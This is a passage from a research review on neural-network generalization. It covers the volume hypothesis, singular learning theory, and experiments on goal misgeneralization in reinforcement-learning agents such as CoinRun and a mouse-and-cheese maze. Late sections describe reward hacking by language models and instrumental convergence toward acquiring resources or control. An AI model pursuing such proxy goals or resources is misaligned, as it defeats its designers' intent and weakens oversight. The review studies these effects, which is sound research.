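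SGD keeps lowering the loss after it has fit the examples, whereas Guess and Check stops, which could make the comparison unfair. Peleg and Hein therefore also compared the random networks with SGD networks trained for only one pass through the data, whose losses, corrected for the scale of the outputs, covered about the same range. At equal loss, the SGD networks were still more accurate on average.

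Peleg and Hein then changed the size of the networks, using up to 32 training images. Widening the layers made SGD more accurate, but the accuracy of Guess and Check stayed about the same. The chance that a random network fit the data did not change either, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made Guess and Check less accurate, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. They attribute that effect to the architecture, and they don't claim it would persist with more data.

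### Estimating how common good solutions are

With larger datasets, researchers can't rely on finding solutions by chance, but they can use methods from statistical physics to estimate how many have a given test accuracy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that classified points on spirals. Among networks with zero training error, the most common ones had very high test accuracy, which was even higher in deeper networks.

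Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then tested several other tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. In many of them, according to Pakman and colleagues' summary, the most common low-loss networks generalized at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. The published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), adds that the advantage is greater in narrower networks. Some of the same researchers studied grokking in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* and found an even larger advantage. They compare training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass, because the optimizer traps the network in a solution that generalizes worse than a typical one.

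These results seem to contradict Peleg and Hein's. Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets and Yang and colleagues much larger ones, so they examined the range between. They studied convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so that volume is simply the number of weight settings. They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. The *Wang–Landau algorithm* estimates it with a random walk, starting from g = 1 everywhere:

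1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new counts, A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, undo it.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current counts by a factor f, initially about 2.7, which makes the walk less likely to return to them.
4. Once the walk has visited all combinations of counts about equally often, replace f with √f and continue until f is almost 1.

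If one combination has a million times as many settings as another, an unguided walk visits it about a million times as often. The visits even out only when the estimates of g differ by the same factor. To save time, Pakman and colleagues allowed at most five training errors and restricted test accuracy to a range around the peak. They divided this range among several walks that could exchange networks. The longest computation took 645 hours.

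Solutions are so much rarer on both sides of the peak that a random training-consistent network would almost certainly have about the peak accuracy. For the base network on MNIST, that accuracy was 28.5% with 30 training images, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 300 images, the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%, and with 600 they were 75.0% and 88.5%. The table gives the leads of gradient descent on the full training set and of SGD, in that order, over random sampling in percentage points.

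| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 11.7 | 13.5 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 / 16.7 | 8.3 / 6.5 | 12.6 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 / 27.1 | 15.4 / 14.9 | 11.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 / 24.6 | 14.4 / 7.3 | 9.1 / 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 / 17.5 | 11.3 / 6.1 | 5.4 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 / 25.6 | 15.5 / 14.9 | 11.5 / 11.7 |

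Every lead was smaller at 600 images than at 30, but between 300 and 600 images the lead grew for both methods in the deeper MNIST network and for SGD in the base and deeper Fashion-MNIST networks. Three of these four increases were about one point or less, and the accuracy of trained networks often varied by several points between runs, so the increases may be noise.

The gap in percentage points can also overstate how fast random sampling catches up, because both methods make fewer errors as the training set grows. In the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent after training on 30 images and 2.2 times as many after training on 600. By this ratio, random sampling fell further behind gradient descent in all three MNIST networks and caught up in all three Fashion-MNIST networks.

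Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. In every case, random solutions also differed less in accuracy as the amount of data grew. This account fits both sets of earlier results, but the gap between trained networks and random solutions did not close in the experiments. With 600 images, trained networks still led by 5 to 14 points. Applying the account to networks with continuous weights and far more data is an extrapolation.

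### Width and depth in a solvable model

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that Guess and Check can be either useless or nearly perfect, depending on the shape of the network. Their model has to reconstruct a matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. A small example shows what there is to learn. Suppose three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known:

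| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 | ? |

Any number for the missing last entry fits the data. But if the matrix has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row, the entry must be 6.

The network represents its answer as a product of d weight matrices, W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁, possibly with a nonlinear function applied between the factors. Its depth is d, and its width k is the size of the inner dimensions. In the limit of large width, the entries of a random product become independent normal variables, so knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved that, as k grows, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. For normally distributed weights, the two methods' probabilities of success differ by at most order 1/√k.

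An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent can avoid this problem in a two-layer linear version of the model. With suitable measurements and small enough starting weights, it is guaranteed to recover the matrix at any width. Together, the two theorems give what Alexander and colleagues believe is the first proof that gradient descent can generalize where Guess and Check cannot.

Depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied, one direction dominates and the product approaches rank one. So if the true matrix has rank one, most products that fit the measurements are close to it, and Guess and Check fails with probability at most of order 1/d.

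The theorem on depth assumes linear layers and rescaled weights, and it covers only true matrices of rank one, the kind that deep random products tend to produce. The theorem on width holds the tolerated training error fixed as the width grows, so it does not rule out that Guess and Check would succeed at each width with a much stricter tolerance. Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements matched both predictions.

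The theorems do not settle how width and depth affect ordinary classifiers. Peleg and Hein found that depth hurt random networks, while Pakman and colleagues found that depth had mixed effects and that width helped slightly in nearly every comparison. Depth probably helps random sampling only when deeper networks tend to produce functions that suit the task.

### The volume around one trained network

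For networks too large for either counting method, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the *local volume* around a single trained network, which is the probability that a random initialization would land in a neighborhood of its weights. They find the edge of this neighborhood by moving away from the trained weights in random directions until the KL divergence between the original and new outputs reaches a fixed threshold. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at about one in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

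Randomly sampled directions usually miss the few directions in which the neighborhood extends furthest, and those contribute most of the volume. The simple estimate in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* is therefore likely too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by using gradient statistics that the optimizer has already collected to sample flat directions more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Their method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so they treat larger estimates as more accurate. They still do not know how close their estimates are to the true value.

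Scherlis and Belrose tested the hypothesis on an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, comparing an ordinary version with one they deliberately overfitted by poisoning its loss. The overfitted network had the smaller local volume at the end of training, but the larger one for much of training, until about step 30,000, when its performance on new images began to diverge from its performance on the poison set. They suggest that poisoning at first only slowed learning, and that the volume shrank once the network began to overfit. They could detect the difference even with clean training images, on which both versions behaved alike.

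Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis but say that confirming any specific version needs more research. The volume of a neighborhood around one network measures neither the total volume of all networks that behave the same way nor the chance that training reaches that behavior. They propose measuring that chance more directly, by estimating the volume of *initial* weights from which training leads to a given behavior.

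### Is volume just another name for simplicity?

Pakman and colleagues object that volume explains little by itself, because whether a solution generalizes well depends on the test as well as the weights. In the coin game, policies that move right occupy the same volume wherever the testers put the coin, but they are good solutions only if the coin is at the right-hand end. Moving the coin can therefore make it false that good solutions fill most of the space, even though the space is unchanged.

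The architecture determines how often random weights produce each function. Simple functions are far more common than complicated ones, by many orders of magnitude in some experiments. On this view, good solutions occupy a large volume when the task has a simple answer, and the volume hypothesis is a consequence of this *simplicity bias* rather than an alternative to it.

The bias is enough to explain why Guess and Check can generalize at all. If a random draw computes the correct function with probability p, the procedure needs at most about 1/p draws, so it effectively chooses among about 1/p functions. The number of examples needed to rule out the functions that generalize badly grows only with log(1/p). Learning a correct function with probability 10⁻¹² therefore takes roughly twice as many examples as learning one with probability 10⁻⁶. This standard argument assumes new inputs come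 from the same source as the training examples.

The objection applies to volume as an explanation of good performance. The hypothesis still makes a substantive claim about training, because simplicity bias in random networks does not imply that SGD follows the same distribution. Peleg and Hein used the same architecture for SGD and Guess and Check, yet the resulting networks differed by more than 13 percentage points.

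### Which of these experiments resembles learning a goal?

Bayes' rule makes clear what training data can do for a random sampler. If two functions f and g both fit the training set S exactly, then

P_B(f|S) / P_B(g|S) = P(f) / P(g)

where P is the probability before any training. Data can eliminate a function but cannot change the odds between functions that remain. Suppose f is a policy that goes to the coin and g is one that moves right. Ten thousand levels with the coin at the right-hand end leave the odds between them exactly where they started.

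None of these experiments trained agents or measured goals, so applying their results to acquired goals is an inference. The amount of data relevant to which of two goals is learned is probably the number of cases in which the goals would lead to different actions, and a very large training set may contain few such cases or none. In that respect, goal learning resembles the experiments with 30 images more than those with 600. Gradient descent differed most from random sampling in the 30-image experiments, so the volume that each goal's policies occupy probably doesn't reliably predict which goal training produces.

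The comparison is imperfect because an agent that has mastered ten thousand levels has learned much about walls, movement and obstacles, and this shared knowledge may favor one goal over the other in ways that experiments with 30 images cannot reproduce. SGD's advantage on small datasets also does not imply that it favors the intended goal. The test images in those experiments followed the same rule as the training images, whereas moving the coin tests a distinction that was absent from training.

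Fan and colleagues' experiment with 60 digits is a closer parallel to the coin game in one way, because training found the better solutions only when additional digits ruled out the large, inaccurate basins. The corresponding data for the coin game would be levels with the coin somewhere else.

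## When does the geometry of reward favor a simpler goal over the intended one?

A learner that has only seen the coin at the right-hand end needs levels with the coin elsewhere to learn the intended goal, but we can't work out how many from the argument from volume. *Singular learning theory* gives an answer for an idealized Bayesian learner. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended it from prediction to reinforcement learning and proved that such a learner can favor a simple policy over a better one until it has enough data.

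### How fast the volume shrinks near a solution

Suppose a network has one weight and its loss is w². The weights with a loss of at most c lie between −√c and √c, an interval of length 2√c. If the tolerance c falls to a hundredth of its value, the length falls to a tenth. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disk of area πc, which shrinks to a hundredth instead. In general, the volume near a solution with a loss within c of the minimum follows the law

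V(c) ≈ k · c^λ

for small c, where k is a constant. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). It is ½ in the first example and 1 in the second. The exact law can also contain a power of log(1/c), which matters less.

A bowl that curves in all of its d directions has an LLC (λ) of d/2. Flatter directions contribute less than ½ each. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example w₁²w₂⁴, which has two weights but an LLC of only ¼. The paper treats the LLC as a measure of complexity, so a solution with a lower LLC is simpler. Singling out a region of volume V takes about −log₂ V bits, so each time the tolerated error halves, describing the solution takes λ more bits.

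Unlike sharpness, the LLC does not depend on the choice of coordinates. In the two-weight network whose solutions lie along ab = 1, sharpness varies across the solutions, but the LLC is ½ at all of them because the loss is half the square of a single quantity, ab − 1. Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters the LLC, so the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to argue against sharpness does not affect it. The LLC is a rate at which volume shrinks, so it also differs from the local volume that Scherlis and Belrose estimated at one fixed tolerance, and from the total volume of all the solutions that behave alike.

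### The free energy formula

Elliott and colleagues' learner uses a Bayesian posterior of the same form as the one in the volume hypothesis, with regret in place of loss. Its data are *trajectories*, each the record of one episode. After n trajectories, it gives the weights w a density proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n·Gₙ(w))

Here φ(w) is the prior density, and Gₙ(w) estimates the regret of the policy with weights w. Other policies, such as earlier versions of the same network, may have produced the trajectories. The estimate corrects for this by counting a trajectory double if the policy with weights w was twice as likely to produce it as the policy that did.

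The *free energy* of a region U of weight space is minus the logarithm of the total weight that the region receives:

Fₙ(U) = −log ∫ exp(−n·Gₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral runs over U, and a region with lower free energy has more of the probability. For a small region around a local minimum w₀ of the regret, Elliott and colleagues derive

Fₙ(U) = n·Gₙ(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms

The first term penalizes regret and grows in proportion to the amount of data, n. The second penalizes complexity and arises because the volume of policies that contribute shrinks as n grows. If a policy's regret exceeds that of w₀ by much more than 1/n, the exponential makes its contribution negligible. The remaining policies occupy a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. The prior affects only the smaller terms, although these can matter when n is small.

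### The critical data size

Suppose policy 1 is simple and policy 2 is better, so that λ₁ < λ₂ but G₁ > G₂. Policy 1 has the lower free energy when nG₁ + λ₁ log n is less than nG₂ + λ₂ log n, which rearranges to

n / log n < (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂)

The left side grows without limit, so the better policy is always favored eventually. The *critical data size* is the value of n at which the two sides are equal.

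For example, Elliott and colleagues' mean LLC estimates for two policies in the experiment described below differ by 202.5. With that LLC gap and an assumed regret gap of 0.02, the right side is about 10,126, and the critical data size is about 118,000 trajectories.

| Trajectories | Extra regret cost of the simple policy | Extra complexity cost of the better policy | Policy with more probability |
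|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,865 | Simple |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 2,191 | Simple |
| 118,000 | 2,360 | 2,365 | About equal |
| 200,000 | 4,000 | 2,472 | Better |

The change is abrupt because these terms are logarithms of probabilities. The two main terms give odds of about 90 million to one for the better policy only 1,000 trajectories past the critical size. The smaller terms can shift the critical size, and an unusual prior can remove the switch altogether.

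### When both goals earn full reward

If both policies have zero regret, only the complexity terms differ, and the odds in favor of the simpler policy grow as n raised to the power of the LLC gap. With a gap of 3, ten times as much data multiplies the odds by a thousand. More data of the same kind therefore only strengthens the preference for the simpler policy.

This is consistent with Bayes' rule. Levels with the coin at the right-hand end leave the odds between "go to the coin" and "move right" unchanged because both functions fit the data exactly. The free energy formula compares regions of weight space, which also contain slightly imperfect policies. New data keep lowering the probability of those policies, and the region with the lower LLC loses its volume more slowly, so its share of the probability rises.

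We can't tell from the formula which goal is simpler. As Levine notes, the theory doesn't imply that the selected solution behaves as its designers intended, and it could equally be a shortcut that works only in training.

### A mouse in an open room

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a simplified version of the cheese maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to compare training methods. A mouse and a piece of cheese occupy different cells of an empty 11 × 11 room. The mouse sees the whole room and moves one cell at a time. If it reaches the cheese on move T, it earns γᵀ⁻¹, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so shorter routes earn more.

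During training, the cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and in a uniformly random cell with probability α. At α = 0, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" both earn full reward, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the trained mouse heads for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. At α = 1, the cheese is no more likely to be in the corner than in any other cell.

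The room allows only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate each policy's regret exactly. They trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. For values of α from 0.4 to 0.7, the regret typically stayed level for long periods and then dropped quickly. The levels corresponded to three policies:

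1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees.
2. The mouse takes a shortest path to the corner, choosing one that passes through the cheese if possible.
3. The mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is.

Some runs skipped the second phase. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, every run did.

To compare complexity, the researchers estimated the LLC in 25 runs that differed only in their random seed, all with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. They chose these settings because this combination produced both transitions in the largest share of runs.

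| Phase | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2. To the corner | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3. To the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The LLC estimates jumped as the regret dropped, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The overall size of the weights rose steadily without such jumps, so the LLC was not simply measuring weight size. A statistical test also rejected the possibility that the LLC was a linear function of the regret (p ≈ 0.0001). During the third phase, the estimates gradually fell while the policy hardly changed, apparently because training was still finding simpler weights for the same behavior.

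### What the LLC estimates measure

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues' method starts at the trained weights, takes many noisy gradient steps while a penalty keeps the weights nearby, and multiplies the average rise in loss by a constant to get an estimate. They checked the method on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true values are known from theory.

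Elliott and colleagues set the constant to 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means the policies sampled around a third-phase solution had about 0.33 more regret than the solution itself, on a scale where a perfect episode earns at most 1. The LLC describes what happens as the tolerance goes to zero, and 0.33 is far from zero. The estimates are therefore good evidence that the third phase tolerates disturbance less than the second, but weaker evidence that the gap is exactly 202.5.

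The LLC is harder to compare when policies tie on regret. Elliott and colleagues repeated the estimates using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the second and third policies both have zero regret. The results varied much more within and between runs, so they do not establish which policy has the lower LLC. The gap measured at α = 0.6 can't be used instead, because the LLC depends on the data distribution. In theory, the simpler goal should be favored when regret is equal, but this experiment does not yet show which goal is simpler.

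### Stopping before the last transition

In the run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, the mouse was still in the second phase after 2,000 gradient steps. If training had stopped there, a designer who wanted a cheese-seeking mouse would have had one that heads for the corner and collects the cheese only on the way. More training would have corrected this. The early policy was already competent, but it pursued a different destination from the final one.

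However, this designer would have noticed the problem. A shortest path to the corner misses the cheese in about 71% of the levels that place the cheese at random, so with α = 0.6 the mouse fails in more than 40% of its training levels. Goal misgeneralization is harder to detect when the goals almost always agree, which here means a small α.

We can calculate the mouse's regret from the geometry of the room. With γ = 0.98, heading for the corner lowers expected reward by about 0.62α, so the assumed gap of 0.02 corresponds to an α of about 0.032. The next table applies the formula to several values of α. It is again an illustration, because it holds the LLC gap at 202.5.

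| α | Regret gap | Critical data size | Levels among them with randomly placed cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 4,600 | 2,700 |
| 0.032 | 0.02 | 118,000 | 3,800 |
| 0.001 | 0.0006 | 5.0 million | 5,000 |
| 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

From the first row to the third, the total rises about a thousandfold, but the number of randomly placed levels less than doubles. This learner needs a few thousand levels that can separate the two goals. Ordinary levels don't help, and they slightly raise that number because they increase log n.

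### The formula gets the order right and the timing wrong

The table's first row describes the actual experiment. Each gradient step used 9,600 trajectories, so if n were the number of trajectories, the second phase should have lost its advantage within the first step. The run described above was still in that phase at step 2,000, after about 19 million trajectories. Gradient descent makes a small change in response to each batch and then discards the batch, whereas a Bayesian learner takes full account of every trajectory. Elliott and colleagues do not claim to know how the two kinds of learning correspond. They used the theory to predict that training would pass through stages and that the LLC would rise from one stage to the next, and both predictions held.

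Relative timing gives a mixed result. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of gradient steps before the second phase with the formula

−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1h

where h = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many moves ahead the mouse's rewards matter. The formula was accurate to within about 9%. A larger h delays the second phase, as the theory suggests, because a patient mouse loses less by wandering. But Elliott and colleagues also reasoned that a larger α gives the mouse more incentive to leave the first phase, and in their fit, raising α by 0.1 delays the second phase by about 69 steps.

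### Where the theorem applies

The theorem requires that no possible trajectory earn more than the best achievable average from the same starting point. This holds in the mouse's room, where each action has only one possible result and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails in a lottery where the best policy is to buy a ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.5, because that policy earns 0.5 on average and a winning trajectory earns 1. Extending the proof to most environments with chance events will require new techniques.

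Comparing a worse policy with a better one further requires that the worse policy be a local minimum of the regret and meet a condition on the variance of the regret estimates. Being a local minimum guarantees that condition only for optimal policies. The policy in the second phase may not be a local minimum. When the cheese is immediately to the mouse's right, the mouse walks away from it. If a small change in the weights could make a step to the right slightly more likely there without altering anything else, it would lower the regret. The plateau would then be a saddle, a point from which the regret falls in some directions. Levine points out that the LLC is undefined at a saddle, although the estimator still returns a number.

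The proof also assumes that a policy's action probabilities are analytic functions of the weights, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid satisfy this, but the mouse's network used ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

### Is gradient descent a Bayesian learner?

According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), SGD approximately samples from a Bayesian posterior that gives the data more or less weight than usual, provided that the steps are small, each batch is a small part of the training set, and the covariance of the gradients changes slowly across weight space. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains why real training departs from this. SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than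 others and depends on the current weights. SGD can also get stuck along directions in which the loss is flat, where a Bayesian learner would not. These flat directions make the LLC low.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction. One example is the loss x₁⁴x₂², which is zero along both axes. The LLC is ½ on the horizontal axis, away from the origin, and ¼ on the vertical axis. Noise constantly pushes the weights off the horizontal axis, and the gradient pushes them back. Because the valley around that axis widens toward the origin, the weights drift along it at about −2/x₁. This drift grows stronger as they approach the vertical axis, and they stay on that axis once they reach it.

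Larsson shows that a similar pull toward lower LLC exists for any analytic loss, which suggests how training could keep simplifying a network after it reaches zero loss. However, Larsson has not proved that the noisy process converges to the limiting motion in the analysis. The result also concerns only movement through solutions connected to the starting point, so it could select between two goals only if a continuous path of full-reward policies led from one to the other.

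Stages from simple to complex can also arise without any Bayesian tradeoff. In a two-layer network without activation functions, suitable starting weights split the learning problem into independent parts, and the strength w of each part follows

dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

where s is the strength it should reach. If both parts start at 0.001, one with s = 4 is half learned at about t = 1.0 and one with s = 1 at about t = 3.5. The network therefore waits near a saddle after learning the first part, even though the equation contains no noise. Corlouer and colleagues found that adding SGD's noise changed how long each stage lasted but not their order. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025) extends this account to ReLU networks, convolutional networks and a simplified form of attention. There, a network first behaves as if it had one unit, then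 two, and so on.

Either explanation fits the mouse's three phases, but which one is right matters for early stopping. If the free energy formula governs training, the mouse stays in the second phase because it has seen too little evidence against the corner. If saddles govern training, it stays there because the gradient is weak, and a different optimizer might move it out of that phase with the same levels.

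Few studies have tested the link directly. Lau and colleagues trained image classifiers with SGD and found that larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC and improved accuracy on new images. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 small networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked, and their grokking times followed the predicted trend only loosely. In a second experiment, with 60 networks that pass through several transitions, even the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

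### Reward hacking and the pursuit of resources

Elliott and colleagues also apply the formula to problems they did not test experimentally, starting with reward hacking in language models. Developers often train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. That model may learn "longer answers are better" because the rule is simple and fits the ratings nearly as well as an accurate notion of quality. Training the language model on this reward would then amplify the mistake.

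Their other suggestion concerns *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources or control. An agent trained in many environments could learn a separate strategy for each, or it could learn the single strategy of acquiring resources in all of them. If the single strategy is simpler, a Bayesian learner could favor it despite its higher regret.

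Both suggestions depend on an LLC gap and a regret gap that Elliott and colleagues did not estimate. Acquiring resources may be simple to describe in words but still require weights as precise as those of the separate strategies. If so, the formula would give it no advantage.

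## Which goals do trained agents pursue when several earn the same reward?

The free energy formula favors the simpler of two goals that earn equal reward, but it doesn't specify which one is simpler. Researchers can also study directly which goal agents pursue, by training them in situations where several goals earn the same reward and then observing what they do where those goals require different actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first such experiments with deep reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, including one that used CoinRun, the game from the coin example.

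### The coin and the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues put the coin next to the wall at the right end of every training level. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still handled the obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

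An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it anyway, because the coin often lies on the way, so the raw success rate can overstate how much the agent pursues the coin. In the replication in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomized levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the small difference.

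This behavior fits the goal "move right", but the agent might also have been heading for the end wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going right, through the wall, every time. PPO also trains a *critic*, which predicts future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic's predictions were highest just before the agent passed the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The policy and the critic therefore followed different things, neither of them the coin, although both had learned from the same rewards in the same levels.

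Shah and colleagues add a condition to the definition of goal misgeneralization that Langosco and colleagues used. Besides competently pursuing the wrong goal, the agent must be capable of achieving the intended one in the new situation. They count it as capable if it could learn to do the task well with much less training than an agent starting from scratch would need. Without this condition, the definition would include agents that never acquired the skills the intended goal requires.

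The learned goal can also lie between two simple descriptions. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Shields had no use once the monsters were gone, but this agent kept collecting more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. It did not ignore the apples, so its goal fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Training rewarded collecting apples, not shields, but pursuing shields worked well enough in short episodes.

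Shah and colleagues point out that their definition cannot predict which goal an agent will learn. As a rough guide, Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often. In their Keys and Chests game, only opening a chest earns reward, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

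### Choices between colored shapes

Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's goals from the sequence of tasks they had trained it on. Their mazes are grids of 8 × 8 cells with randomly placed walls and one goal object. The object is a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue, which gives 12 combinations. The agent sees the maze as an image. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a reward of −0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it.

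They first trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for three million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another three million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue in the second stage because it would have been a mirror image of red to the network. This produced 108 agents in all, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two.

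Each test maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added a new color, green, and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

To check whether the choices formed a consistent pattern, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The probability of choosing object A over object B should then be

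P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

where s_A and s_B are the scores. Suppose an agent chooses A over B three times out of four, and B over C three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so the formula requires odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or nine choices out of ten. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could not fit any set of scores.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would prefer in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This is an average over nearly 300 agents, including others that they had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Two dozen scores summarize most of what an agent does in 276 situations that it never encountered in training. An agent must show this kind of regularity to have a goal in the behavioral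 sense, but a simple agent that steers toward whatever looks most like its training object would also produce consistent scores.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the color of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond was an exception and preferred red objects to diamonds.

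The second pattern is that early values persist. Brown and Young trained an agent on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, and it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. Across all agents trained in two stages, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents that never trained on them.

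Third, an existing value can block a new one. When an agent had already learned to pursue a red object of another shape, training on a red cross mostly strengthened its preference for red. This agent valued crosses much less than one that had started with the red cross.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's model, *latent policy gradients*, reproduces these patterns by simulating training with ten adjustable numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. The model gives an object the value

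v = φ · Sw

φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the object's color and shape, and w holds the ten adjustable numbers, or latent variables. S is a table, shared by all agents, that controls how strongly each feature responds to training. With one object in the maze, the model's agent reaches it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

During each simulated training stage, w changes by gradient ascent on

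J = p + τ·h(p)

where h(p) is the entropy, which is highest when p = ½. The entropy term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The gradient is zero when v = 1/τ, so enough training on an object brings its value to the same level whatever it was before. With the fitted τ of 0.698, that level is about 1.43, and the simulated agent reaches the object 81% of the time.

The object's color and shape share the required increase in value in proportion to their strengths. The fitted strengths, read from S, are about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Under S, training on one feature can also slightly raise or lower the value of another. If we ignore these effects and start every value at zero, the model gives the following results.

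| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

The first two rows show why shape dominates for the cross but not for the diamond. In the third row, all three patterns appear together. After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.81 because it is red, so the second stage has to add only 0.63 instead of 1.43, and the cross shape gets a share of that. Nothing in the second stage lowers the value of diamonds. Reversing the order raises the value of the cross from 0.41 to 0.95, and Brown and Young observed such order effects when the two goals shared a feature.

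Psychologists have long used a similar equation, the Rescorla–Wagner model, to describe conditioning in animals. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because it already expects the food.

The full model has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error as the KL divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes.

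| Prediction method | Average error |
|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Only the last training goal counts | 0.204 |
| All training goals count, but not their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Feature values fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |

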